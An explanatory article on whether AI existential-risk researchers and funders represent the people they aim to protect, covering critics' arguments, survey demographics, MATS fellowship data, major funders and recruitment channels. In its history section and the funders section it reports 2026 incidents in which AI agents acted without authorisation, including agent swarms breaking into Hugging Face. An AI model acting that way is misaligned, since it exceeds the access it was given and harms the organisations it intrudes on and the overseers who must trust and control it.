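# Representation in AI existential-risk work: whose values and problems set the priorities

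## What does the charge of unrepresentativeness claim?

Existential-risk research on AI is the study of how advanced AI could cause human extinction, or similarly permanent damage, and how to prevent it. A fairly small community of researchers, donors and company staff does most of this work. For about ten years, critics have charged that this community does not represent the people it is trying to protect. In its simplest form, the charge is that the people who warn about extinction are mostly well-off men in rich countries. Hiring algorithms rarely screen them out, face recognition works on their faces, and they do not label disturbing images for a few dollars a day. Critics say these men worry about extinction because it is one of the few harms from AI that could reach them.

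If the critics are right, money and political attention may have gone to the wrong problems, or the wrong people may have chosen the problems. Much of the disagreement comes from treating these two complaints as one.

### The terms of the dispute

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who later ran the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, first formally defined the concept in 2002. Few people dispute the part about extinction, but the part about potential is harder to apply. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021) points out that people must agree on what humanity's potential is before they can say what threatens it.

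AI might bring about such a catastrophe in several ways. The best known is misalignment, in which a very capable system pursues a goal that differs from what its makers intended, and people can no longer correct it. O'Connell (2026), in *For 10 years I've listened to people say AI will kill us all*, retells Bostrom's illustration, in which a stationery company instructs a superintelligent AI (one far more capable than any human) to maximise the production of paper clips. The system turns all available matter, including people, into paper clips and paper-clip factories, because nobody built human welfare into its goal. Bostrom meant the story to be absurd, and O'Connell did not find it convincing, but it illustrates the worry that an AI could cause a catastrophe without malice. Another route is misuse, for example when a terrorist group uses AI to help build a biological weapon. People might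 also gradually lose control of their societies as AI systems take over more of the decisions, without any single event that kills people.

AI safety is the research field concerned with misalignment, misuse and loss of control of highly capable AI, though some people use the name more broadly. *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) compares the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights with SB 1047, a 2024 California bill. In the Blueprint, safety covers discrimination and bias in the ordinary use of AI. In the bill, it mainly means preventing mass casualties and very large financial damage, so a system could meet either standard and fail the other.

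AI ethics is the field that studies the harms AI does to people and groups, such as discrimination, surveillance and unfair decisions. Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026) also lists the exploitation of workers, the environmental cost of data centres, autonomous weapons and the concentration of power in technology companies. Some of these topics could belong to either AI ethics or AI safety.

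Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. Its members concentrated on global poverty at first, but many later turned to AI, pandemics and other large-scale dangers, and the movement became an early source of people and money for AI safety. Some members are longtermists, who hold that improving the very long-run future is a key moral priority of our time, partly because of how many people could live in it. Cremer and Kemp cite a low estimate of 10¹⁶ future people if humanity never leaves Earth. Lowering the probability of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point (10⁻⁸) would then save 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives in expectation, or a hundred million, which is more than almost any programme for people alive today could save. Critics object that this lets hypothetical people outweigh real ones. But a person can fear extinction without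 accepting any of this reasoning, because anyone who expects a catastrophe within a decade or two need only count the people already alive.

### How the charge developed

Kate Crawford, then a researcher at Microsoft, gave the charge its best-known early form in the New York Times essay *Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem* in June 2016. Warnings from Bostrom and Elon Musk had by then attracted millions of dollars, and Crawford called the worry a distraction from existing harms. Google's photo software had labelled pictures of black people as gorillas. Crawford also reported a finding by the investigative newsroom ProPublica that software for predicting reoffending was twice as likely to flag black defendants wrongly as future criminals (The New York Times, 2016). She wrote that the loudest people giving the warnings were "affluent white men" and that "perhaps for them, the biggest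 threat" was an artificial apex predator (reprinted by the blog Boing Boing). With "perhaps", Crawford offered the link between who these men were and what they feared as a conjecture.

Five years later, two researchers inside the field made the charge. Carla Zoe Cremer, who worked at Bostrom's institute, and Luke Kemp, who worked at its Cambridge counterpart, argued that the most influential approach to existential risk rests on a moral outlook that few people share. Crawford had wanted attention to move to other problems, but Cremer and Kemp considered the study of global catastrophe vital. They wanted a more diverse field to carry it out and a wider public to judge the resulting policies.

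Two open letters brought the dispute to a much larger audience in 2023. In March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks, called for a six-month pause in training the most advanced systems. Thousands of people signed, including Musk. The sharpest objection came from the Distributed AI Research Institute, which the computer scientist Timnit Gebru had founded after leaving Google. TRT World's *Utopian and dystopian scenarios of AI do not lead to concrete regulations* recounts the institute's argument that the letter both frightened the public and advertised the products. In May more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. They included the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading AI companies, and Rolling Stone India remarked that the men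 warning of a crisis had built the technology themselves. From then on, critics could point to the commercial motives of those warning about extinction as well as their social position. Kamala Harris, then US vice-president, raised the objection at the British summit on AI safety that November. If an abusive partner threatens a woman with explicit deepfakes, she asked, "is that not existential for her?"

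The argument returned in September 2026. Over the summer OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed incidents in which their AI agents acted without authorisation. In one, swarms of OpenAI's agents broke into the software platform Hugging Face. On 8 September a young researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned from Anthropic and accused the companies of "gambling with our lives", as Texas Public Radio reported. General newspapers and evening television were soon covering extinction. In Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the linguist Emily Bender complained about how the press decided who counted as an expert. She said it listened credulously to insiders, whether they praised the technology or feared it, and labelled outside critics as sceptics. On 1 October, in an interview with Goodman (2026) published as *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs*, Gebru accused the companies of "a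 ploy for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to shape the rules in their own favour.

### Four claims in one charge

Crawford's remark about affluent white men already contains several claims, and later critics have added to them. It helps to give each a name.

The claim about composition is that the community's members come from a narrow range of people. Surveys, staff lists and grant records can settle it if the people counting agree on which population to compare the community with. A group that looks unusual compared with the world's population may look ordinary compared with the computer science departments it recruits from.

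Influence is the claim that this narrowness shapes the agenda. It is much harder to establish, because it requires showing that people with other lives would have picked other problems. A match between who the researchers are and what they study is not enough. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and David Sacks are also rich men from Silicon Valley, but they want AI development to go faster, and Andreessen has called the fear of extinction overblown. Wealth and gender therefore cannot produce the fear by themselves, though they could make it more likely. Comparing people who know equally much about AI but differ in background would give better evidence, as would tracing how hiring and grants steer researchers towards some topics. Someone who doubts that race or gender matters much could still accept another version of the influence claim. According to a Noema essay excerpted in Slashdot's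 *Are Warnings of Superintelligence 'Inevitability' Masking a Grab for Power?*, talk of superintelligence spreads because "a well-resourced movement has given it money and access to power".

The error claim is that this unrepresentativeness has made the agenda worse. It has a factual form (AI will not cause extinction) and a comparative one (perhaps it could, but other harms deserve more of the effort). Sara Hooker, a former Google researcher who co-founded the company Adaption, defends the factual form in NDTV's *Extinction Not A Credible Risk*. She recalls that Sam Altman, now head of OpenAI, thought an early language model, GPT-2, too dangerous to release, and says that it now seems quaint. One false alarm about a weak model is limited evidence about systems that have since broken into another company's platform, although a break-in is still far from extinction. Judging the error claim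 requires evidence about the risk of extinction from AI, the size of present harms, and how much further work on either would achieve. The community's make-up is only indirect evidence, a reason to suspect that its members have overlooked something. Any such gap may be one of expertise rather than demographics. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* passes on the complaint that most insiders who predict extinction know very little about the fields in which they imagine the disaster beginning. This complaint would apply even if the insiders were demographically representative.

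The legitimacy objection is that the wrong people are deciding. Hooker also makes it when she says that the debate over slowing AI down is about "who gets to dictate who slows down". Her objection doesn't depend on her view of the extinction risk. To the reply that scholars only write papers and decide nothing, Cremer and Kemp answer that ideas from the field had already reached a report by the UN Secretary-General and advice to the British government. The extent of the community's power is a factual question, but whether it is entitled to that power depends on an argument about who should have a say when a decision affects everyone, which no finding about the dangers of AI could supply.

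Each claim can be true while others are false. In June 1945 the Franck committee, a narrow group of seven men at a Chicago laboratory, correctly warned the American government that a surprise nuclear attack on Japan would set off an arms race. In March 2020 the World Health Organization, which has 194 member states and staff from all over the world, wrongly told the public that Covid-19 was not airborne. A surgeon may correctly judge that a patient needs an operation and still have no right to begin until the patient agrees. Cremer and Kemp concede that representativeness "says nothing about whether its philosophical pillars are wrong or right". They argue that relying on one unusual outlook is risky when nobody knows which outlook is correct.

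### The reply that extinction would kill everyone

The simplest defence of the community is that everyone has an interest in avoiding extinction, which would kill the data labeller in Nairobi along with the executive in San Francisco. On 5 October 2026, Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, made this point to the New York City Council when asked about competition with China: "Misaligned AI is everyone’s adversary" (Ya Libnan, *AI researcher warns ‘we are racing to build and grow our own adversary’*, 2026).

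This point has considerable force. Cremer and Kemp themselves expect most people to agree that extinction should be avoided, and they cite philosophers who reject longtermism but still think extinction terrible, for instance because of the suffering it would cause. The known dissenters don't help the critics much either, because they belong to the same technical elite whose fears the critics consider unrepresentative. According to Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024), Google co-founder Larry Page has reportedly called efforts to prevent AI-driven extinction "speciesist", and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of machine learning, has said that "we should not resist succession" by AI.

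The reply therefore answers one version of the error claim, that preventing extinction is a concern of the rich that benefits nobody else. If the danger is real and the work reduces it, the people whom AI already harms benefit too. But the reply doesn't refute the rest of the error claim. An asteroid strike could also kill everyone, and how much it makes sense to spend on preventing one still depends on how likely it is and what the money would achieve. The reply also doesn't address the disputed half of the definition, since people who all want to survive may want very different futures.

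Even if AI threatens everyone, the people working on the risk may be unrepresentative, as a defender can readily admit. Less obviously, their circumstances may also influence which problems get priority. Suppose a block of flats has a crack in its foundations. A collapse would kill every tenant, but those whose heating has failed will call the landlord about the heating, while the warm tenants have time to read the structural survey. Their comfort explains why they were the ones to raise the alarm, but the crack may still be there.

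The reply is weakest on legitimacy, because people who agree about the danger can disagree about the remedy. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who ranks AI as the largest existential risk of the coming century, has recommended research into making advanced AI safe. Cremer and Kemp would have him consider a moratorium or ask citizens what they want. Bostrom has discussed ubiquitous surveillance as a protection against catastrophic technologies. Hooker expects that a slowdown on terms set by the largest companies would leave everyone else with less access to AI. Extinction would kill everyone, but the burdens of these measures would fall very unevenly, and a shared wish to survive does not determine who should bear them.

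## Who does AI existential-risk work, and who pays for it?

Nobody keeps a register of the people who work on existential risk from AI, so a head count can't settle the claim about the field's composition. The field is small. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimates that its technical side had the equivalent of 620 full-time staff in 2025. It also counts more than 300 researchers who list AI governance as a subject on Google Scholar, up from 45 in 2022. The demographic figures come from groups that overlap with the field: effective altruists, readers of one online forum, and applicants to the field's largest research fellowship.

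### Effective altruists

The research organisation Rethink Priorities regularly surveys the effective altruism movement, and 2,078 people responded in 2024. Of these, 68.8% were men, 26.3% were women, and 4.9% were non-binary or described themselves in another way. Three-quarters were white and 10.3% were Asian, and the median age was 31. About 30% of those who named a university had attended one ranked in the top 25. Politically, 70% of respondents placed themselves on the left and 4.5% on the right.

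In *EA Survey 2024*, Elsey and Moss report that 34.4% of respondents lived in the United States, 13.5% in Britain and 32% in the rest of Europe. About 7% lived in low- and middle-income countries, which have more than four-fifths of the world's population, and roughly half of that group lived in Brazil, India, China or the Philippines. Some respondents had moved from another country, including about a third of those in Britain and 12.4% of those in the United States. Immigration does not always add a very different outlook, though. Switzerland had the highest proportion of immigrants among its respondents, 62%, and most of them came from Germany or France.

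The gender balance has hardly changed since 2020. Men were 70.5% of respondents that year, 66.2% in 2022 and 68.8% in 2024. People who joined the movement recently include more women than people who joined early, which could mean that recruitment has improved or that women who joined early have since left. The white share appears to have fallen, from 81.5% in 2020 to 78.0% in 2022 and 75.0% in 2024, according to the series published with the 2024 results. But Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020* originally reported that 75.9% of respondents chose only "white", which would mean the share has barely changed. The later series is probably the better guide because it is meant for comparing years, but the two figures for 2020 differ by nearly as much as the share appears to have fallen.

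All these figures come from people who chose to answer the survey. About 40% fewer people answered in 2024 than in 2022, and Rethink Priorities suspects that less committed members are the most likely to skip it. Nobody knows the movement's true composition, so the figures can't be corrected for any resulting bias.

The survey is also an imperfect guide to AI safety. Effective altruists also work on causes such as global health and farm animals, and only 28.7% of respondents gave full-time work on any of these causes, including AI safety, as their main way of doing good, so AI safety staff are almost certainly a minority of them. The survey also misses AI safety researchers who want nothing to do with the movement. AI safety shares donors and a history with effective altruism and has drawn many of its people from it, but the field's makeup may differ from the survey's percentages.

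### Researchers and would-be researchers

For *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024) surveyed about 125 alignment researchers, who work on preventing misalignment. The respondents were a more male group than the effective altruists, with 84% men and about nine men for every woman, which implies that about 7% were neither. Most were under 30, and only four called themselves conservative. The sample included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and many smaller organisations, and 18% said they led or helped to lead an organisation. But Berg and colleagues recruited almost everyone through posts on LessWrong, a forum where much of the early discussion of AI risk took place, so researchers who never read it had little chance of taking part.

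Better data exist on who is trying to enter the field. MATS is a fellowship that places about 120 people at a time with established AI safety researchers. According to Ryan Kidd of MATS, 80% of those who took part before 2025 now work on AI safety, so whom it admits affects who will be working in the field in a few years. MATS's *C6 — Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?* gives the gender of applicants in four successive cohorts, and of those the mentors judged good enough to take on.

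| Cohort | Women among applicants | Men who met the mentors' bar | Women who met the mentors' bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 24% | 8.2% | 11.1% |
| 8 | 27% | 7.0% | 5.3% |
| 9 | 29% | 9.3% | 10.2% |
| 10 | 31% | 8.3% | 7.0% |

Women met the bar at a higher rate than men in cohorts 7 and 9 and at a lower rate in cohorts 8 and 10. Across all four cohorts, the rates were nearly the same: 194 of 2,376 men (8.2%) and 77 of 989 women (7.8%). On these numbers, the shortage of women arises mostly before MATS reviews applications.

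For the tenth cohort, in summer 2026, MATS also replaced separate reviews by each mentor's group with a centralised and partly blinded review. A language model first removed applicants who clearly fell below a minimum standard. Language models then scored the remaining applications against set criteria, and about 600 of the roughly 2,200 applicants went on to the mentors, who ranked them. Women's success rate was 1.3 percentage points below men's, after being 0.9 points above in cohort 9. If mentors favour people like themselves, one might have expected the new process to help women. But with only 30 successful women in cohort 10, chance could easily produce a difference of that size, and MATS saw no dramatic shift.

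One cohort under the new system is not enough to rule out an effect of blinding, especially as the applicant pool grew by about 70% at the same time. The gender records are also incomplete. MATS's *C7 — How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* lists 2,210 completed applications for the tenth cohort, but the gender analysis covers only 1,373 of them. For cohorts 7 and 8, MATS had to use a proxy for the mentors' verdict. MATS drew no firm conclusion about race, because most racial groups were small and the cohort 9 records did not include many applicants' race.

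Treating applicants equally also leaves the senior ranks unchanged. MATS counted four men for every woman among its fellows in the winter of 2023–24, and twelve for every woman among its mentors, who choose the projects the fellows work on.

### How much of this is computing in general?

Most AI safety researchers train in computer science or a neighbouring subject, so it makes sense to compare their gender balance with that of computing. *A Data Story*, an anonymous compilation of figures from UNESCO, Stanford's AI Index and other sources, puts women at 12% of AI researchers, 16% of AI faculty and 22% of what it calls AI talent. The share depends on who counts as working in AI, and the figures should be treated as approximate because the compilation is unsigned. Women were a larger share of the effective altruists (26%) and of the latest MATS applicants (31%) than of any of these groups.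 They were roughly 9% of the alignment researchers in the 2024 survey, somewhat below the lowest of the three figures.

Most of the gender imbalance in AI safety therefore seems to be inherited from computing. This is a fair defence against the charge that the field turns women away, but it does much less to answer the claim that a shortage of women distorts the research agenda. Any such distortion would be the same wherever the shortage began. A gender count of AI ethics researchers would help test that claim, because they study the same technology but chose different problems. If the proportion of men were just as high among them, gender would be a poor explanation for that choice.

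The demographics of computing are a weaker explanation for the geographic imbalance. Researchers from China and India make up a large part of machine learning, yet low- and middle-income countries together supplied 7% of the effective altruists surveyed. The data on race are harder to interpret. Elsey and Moss warn that the survey's racial categories come from the United States and fit other countries poorly. They add that a racial gap between the movement and a country's population may reflect the movement's unusual levels of education and income, which also differ by race.

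The evidence on class is thin and old. Neither the 2024 survey's demographic results nor the MATS analysis covers parents' income or education. In 2020, 17.2% of effective altruists said they were the first generation of their family to attend university. The figure was 11.5% among those living in the United States, whereas a third of American students in 2011–12 had parents who had not attended college. Some of that gap comes from the universities the movement recruits from, since only about 15% of Harvard's students are first-generation. Few respondents recalled frequent worry about money or work in their childhood home, though Rethink Priorities had no comparable figure for the wider population. About 2% of applicants to MATS cohorts 6 to 9 had not been to college themselves. The field may well be narrower by class than by gender, but nobody can tell by how much from these figures.

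### The funders

Far fewer people control the money than carry out the research. *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest for people seeking grants, lists eleven philanthropic funders with their 2025 giving and expected 2026 giving. Many of its figures are estimates, and some money appears twice because one funder gives through another. The table shows the five largest funders, using Coefficient Giving's own totals instead of the digest's estimate for 2025.

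| Funder | Where the money comes from | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Mainly a Facebook fortune | $351M | Over $1B |
| Longview Philanthropy | Wealthy donors whom it advises | $60M | $350M |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Jaan Tallinn | $35M | $30M |
| Macroscopic | A Swiss non-profit's funds | $30M | $100M |
| OpenAI Foundation | A large stake in OpenAI | None | $250M |

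The six smaller funders together gave less than $30 million in 2025, and Coefficient Giving supplied about 70% of the philanthropic total. Its share should fall to about 56% in 2026, even as its own spending nearly triples, because Longview and the OpenAI Foundation are growing faster. Its share of all AI safety spending must be smaller, since AI companies pay for their own safety teams and taxpayers pay for government institutes.

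Coefficient Giving was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna launched it in 2011, and their fortune has supplied most of the $7 billion it has given away, as Smith (2026) reports in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. Tuna told Stanford PACS, a centre for the study of philanthropy, that most people had advised the couple to follow their passions. They had no fixed ideas about where to give, so they paid researchers to compare causes. Many of the early staff sympathised with effective altruism, and AI became one of the causes they recommended. The organisation now also directs money from donors outside the couple's foundation, and its *2025 Letter from the CEO* puts that money at more than $200 million for the year across all its causes.

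Coefficient Giving's spending on AI safety has grown very quickly. It committed $168 million to technical research, security and fieldbuilding in 2024, $351 million in 2025, and $352 million in August 2026 alone, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. The largest grant, $160 million, created a new research organisation called Resolution under the computer scientist Geoffrey Irving. To move faster, Coefficient Giving has cut the number of people who must actively approve a grant, typically to one besides the staff member who investigated it.

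Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped to build Skype, became a major funder of the field long before most others did. He reports in *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview* that he funded $51 million in grants that year, across all his causes. He had pledged at least 20,000 times the 2024 low in the price of the cryptocurrency ether, which was $2,100, so his minimum was $42 million. Much of his giving passes through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, where part-time recommenders estimate how much good extra money would do at each organisation. Tallinn's own estimates also enter the calculation, according to the fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*. The recommenders bring in more opinions than a single donor would have, though Tallinn still supplies the money.

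Apart from the OpenAI Foundation, the big donors in the *AI safety funder bulletin* have supported the field for many years. AI's sudden fame has not yet brought in much money from newly persuaded donors. That could change if OpenAI and Anthropic sell shares to the public, as both plan to do. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe has estimated that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees would then hold about $370 billion for philanthropy. Giving away a tenth of it each year would come to $37 billion across all causes, and even a small part of that would exceed everything donors now spend on AI safety.

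A wave of donors from two AI companies would make the field less dependent on Facebook money, though hardly more representative. It would also create a conflict of interest, as TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* points out. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI let in outside investigators from two organisations, one of which, Redwood Research, is funded largely by grants from Coefficient Giving. If the next round of money comes from shares in AI companies, the budget for examining those companies will rise and fall with the value of the shares. It would shrink in a crash, perhaps just when the companies were cutting corners to survive. The Redwood grant does not have this problem, since most of Coefficient Giving's money comes from a social media fortune. AI developers already pay for some outside research directly. They and several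 philanthropic partners set up a fund of more than $10 million in late 2023, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, but that is about 1% of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit this year.

The United States, Britain and several other countries run government institutes for AI safety. In principle, these answer to voters, unlike foundations. Alexander Berger, the head of Coefficient Giving, told Smith that the institutes have struggled to keep their staff and that governments act more slowly than donors can. He also argued that philanthropy should support causes that have a strong ethical case but would not win a majority vote. Critics object to this practice when they ask who gave these donors the right to choose.

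The digest covers only funders of AI safety, so its totals can't be used to compare AI safety funding with what other foundations spend on present harms of AI, such as discrimination, surveillance and the treatment of data workers. Coefficient Giving's own accounts do allow a comparison with spending on other kinds of present suffering. In 2026 it set aside about $1 billion for global health charities, roughly what it expects to commit to AI safety, although TNW notes that the organisation called the health money a one-off surge. The donors most worried about AI therefore still fund global health, but this is little evidence of whether they would fund research on problems such as biased hiring software.

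### A grantee with one possible funder

In a monopsony, a market with a single buyer, the buyer can largely set the terms because the sellers have no one else to sell to. Lewars (2026), in *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*, argues that many organisations funded by Coefficient Giving are close to the sellers' position. In his view, the test is whether anyone else could become an organisation's main funder if the present one left, not how many funders the field has.

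Epoch AI, which tracks and forecasts progress in AI, illustrates how hard it would be for another funder to replace Coefficient Giving. Epoch AI's *Support us* page lists grants since June 2022 totalling about $47.8 million from Coefficient Giving, as well as $646,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $600,000 from Tallinn. Coefficient Giving's latest renewal is $68 million over three years, or almost $23 million a year. If Coefficient Giving withdrew, the Survival and Flourishing Fund would have to spend about three-quarters of its expected 2026 giving to replace that funding. It could not do the same for Redwood, to which Coefficient Giving has recommended more than $70 million over two years.

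Other grantees depend less on Coefficient Giving. The research group FAR.AI raised more than $30 million in 2025 from several funders, including Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the developers' joint fund, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). If it lost Coefficient Giving's support, it would still have other funders to turn to.

When an organisation has no alternative funder, one programme officer's uncertain judgement can decide whether it survives. Lewars, who advises wealthy donors, says he has sat in strategy meetings where people asked, "what will Coefficient Giving think of that?" This concern can affect an organisation's plans even if the funder gives no instructions. The officer's blind spots also matter more, because a project the officer overlooks can't get funding elsewhere. A scandal or a lost fortune would hurt every grantee at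 once. The field experienced this on a smaller scale in 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed along with its charitable foundation, which had supplied only a small part of the field's money. The training route depends on the same source as well. Kidd describes MATS as "well-funded by Coefficient Giving".

Lewars takes seriously the risk that having more funders would get more harmful projects funded. When any funder can back a project alone, a harmful project needs to persuade only the most optimistic one. Suppose each funder has a 5% chance of mistaking a particular harmful project for a good one. A single funder would then support it 5% of the time, but with fifteen funders deciding independently, the chance that at least one supports it is 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or about 54%. More funders also help good projects. If each funder has a 50% chance of rejecting a sound proposal, it fails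 half the time with one funder but only one time in eight with three (0.5³). Lewars concludes that the field needs a handful of large funders who compare their assessments. He acknowledges that he runs an advisory business and a fund that could gain from this conclusion.

A second large funder would help with the blind spots only if its staff had different perspectives. Lewars concedes that new foundations might add little variety if they recruited from the same small circle as the old ones. He thinks they could recruit more widely, and mentions the roughly 260,000 aid workers who recently lost their jobs.

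## How could a community's make-up shape what it works on?

Anyone who claims that a new foundation staffed by former aid workers would fund different research has to explain what about the staff would change their choices. Critics of a community's make-up usually point to race, gender and wealth. But members can also have similar moral views or similar training, and either might shape the agenda more.

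### Background, moral views and training

Demographic narrowness means that members share characteristics such as gender, race, class or nationality. It could affect research because people learn about some problems from experience. Someone arrested because of a false face-recognition match, for example, knows about the problem without reading a paper on it. Ideological narrowness means that members share moral views, such as the view that losing future generations would be as bad as harming people alive today. Disciplinary narrowness means that members have similar training. When an AI system harms someone, a computer scientist may look for a badly specified goal, while a sociologist may ask why an employer or a police force bought the system.

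These kinds of narrowness are hard to separate because they tend to occur together. A recruiter who visits the computer science department of a rich university will meet mostly young men with quantitative training, whatever the recruiter is looking for. But they call for different remedies. A safety laboratory could replace half its men with women who had the same degrees and moral views. If its projects stayed the same, gender probably hadn't determined them.

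Researchers' training can narrow what a field works on, even when its subject is discrimination. For *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor*, Widder (2024) interviewed 75 researchers, developers, open-source contributors and activists about what counts as legitimate work in AI ethics. He found that automated and quantified approaches had gained some legitimacy, while people who argued from lived experience found it harder to be heard. Recruiting more people with first-hand experience of a harm would change little if their colleagues considered only what can be measured.

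### An outside study of the community

Shazeda Ahmed, then at Princeton, and four colleagues studied how the AI safety community recruits people and produces knowledge. *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska, Ahlawat and colleagues, 2024) treats that community as an "epistemic community", one with shared values and shared ways of deciding what counts as knowledge. Ahmed recalls in Overthink's *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed* that they began in 2022 with the grants of the FTX charity that later collapsed. They then examined four areas of the community's work: online community-building (including career advice and web forums), forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions.

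Their main argument is that each of these activities both brings in people and produces ideas. A forum post about a risk may persuade a student to change career, and the student may later write similar posts. A prize competition can attract newcomers with its money and produce essays that others build on. In this way a small group can grow quickly and keep its common outlook, which its members carry into companies, universities and policy organisations.

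The study makes a good case that these channels exist, but it can't show how much any of them changes people's priorities. Ahmed and her colleagues deliberately left out the AI ethics community, so they had no comparison group. AI ethics has its own conferences, reading lists and grants, and these have spread a different agenda.

The way the study picks out its subject raises a further difficulty. *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) gives the usual definition of an epistemic community as a network of people with recognised expertise and a claim to policy-relevant knowledge. Ahmed and her colleagues also require shared values. In a passage quoted in *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), they describe AI safety practitioners as people interested in preventing "catastrophic long-term events" caused by machine learning. If researchers select a group by its priority, its members will necessarily share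 that priority, and studying them will reveal little about where it came from.

The common background that Ahmed described to Overthink was mostly academic training. Many members had studied computer science, engineering, statistics or mathematics, and some had studied philosophy or physics. This supports the claim that the community drew on a narrow range of disciplines, and the shared interest in effective altruism supports a similar claim about its ideology. Neither is evidence that race or gender influenced the direction of the research.

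Ahmed, who is also a critic of the field, objected in UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed* that work premised on human-level AI gets far more money than work on everyday harms. The journal published the study in a special issue on AI ideology, whose editors complained that a few industrialists constrain what computer scientists can say (quoted in Hendrix 2024, *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*). But researchers who want to improve AI safety have taken the study's description seriously. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) draws on it to warn of monoculture, in which everyone works from the same assumptions, and proposes that researchers publish enough of their materials for outsiders to check their claims.

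### How people join

Many people first encounter the field at university. 34th Street Magazine's *Saving Everyone, Everywhere, Across Space and Time* (2026) describes students discussing their career plans at the first general meeting of a revived effective altruism club at the University of Pennsylvania, whose president is an engineering student. A few of the undergraduates who join a club like this to do good come to want to work on AI risk, but the club can only reach people who attend that university and have a free evening.

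Friends also recruit some of the community's members. *Now What?*, a post on LessWrong, criticises the reasoning of newcomers who think they can multiply their impact by bringing in "two other people like me". It objects that if everyone recruited, nobody would do the research. The words "like me" matter for the influence claim because friends tend to resemble each other in age, education and outlook, so recruitment through friends reproduces the community's narrowness in all three.

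Employers also rely on personal connections when they hire. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was hiring for a new team, told Transformer for its article *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that strangers need vetting and that hiring someone he already knows is much easier. This is a sensible way for a small team to save time, especially if its members think they have only a few years. But it disadvantages applicants with no contacts in Berkeley, San Francisco or London, who have to prove themselves in ways that the team's friends do not.

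A little career advice can redirect decades of a person's work. A student arrives with a general wish to be useful and leaves with the adviser's ranking of problems and a list of vacancies. If the ranking is wrong, many students will make the same mistake. The advice and vacancies also seem to suit beginners better than people in mid-career. In *New talent is coming to AI safety*, 13 professionals with an average of 15 years' experience called entering the field the most complicated career change they had made. They came from technology, policy, law, consulting and similar work, so the difficulty may be keeping out people who would broaden the range of professional backgrounds in the field.

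Interested people then move into jobs through fellowships. For *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Christopher Clay collected the LinkedIn profiles of 647 current and former fellows of nine programmes, including MATS, to find out how they moved through the field. Of these fellows, 139 (21.5%) had done at least one other AI safety fellowship. MATS tends to come late, with 15.1% of its fellows doing another programme before it and 6.9% doing one afterwards. ERA, another research fellowship, tends to come early, with 9.5% doing another programme before it and 20.2% afterwards. Thirteen people had moved directly between ERA and GovAI, which works on AI governance, and another thirteen between MATS and SPAR, a mentoring programme.

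A fellow who attends two programmes has satisfied two sets of reviewers, who may well share ideas about what good research looks like. But fellows move from one programme to another less often than the idea of a pipeline suggests. Nearly four in five of Clay's fellows listed no second fellowship, and he concludes that most programmes take people from outside the usual sequence. The true overlap is probably higher, because people often leave less prestigious programmes off their profiles, and the data leave out those who listed no fellowship at all.

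Clay estimates that about 80% of the alumni still work in AI safety, although he judged this quickly and without a formal definition. He doesn't know how many would have entered the field without a fellowship. There is similar uncertainty at an earlier stage. According to a post in LessWrong's *AI Alignment Fieldbuilding*, 5% of participants in a 2022 alignment course worked on AI safety before the course, and 37% did later. The course may have changed their plans, or it may have attracted people who were already heading into the field.

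### How members choose their projects

Once people have joined, grants affect which projects they can afford to pursue, and funders back the proposals that fit their idea of a promising project. Effective altruists try to make such choices systematic by measuring and ranking the options. Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott compared effective altruists' work on neglected tropical diseases, cultured meat and AI safety, and argue that claims to scientific and technical expertise were central in all three. A researcher who wants to spend a year interviewing data workers may find it hard to quantify the benefit, and could lose funding to a project whose result is less important but easier to measure.

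Money and mentors can concentrate effort on one topic, as the recent enthusiasm for mechanistic interpretability shows. This research tries to work out how a neural network computes its answers by examining its internal parts. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the enthusiasm misguided and attributed it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers, according to the publication Transformer. Some researchers in language processing complained that newcomers to interpretability kept rediscovering existing methods. But the money also drew in outsiders, as some language-processing academics took up the topic because students wanted supervisors.

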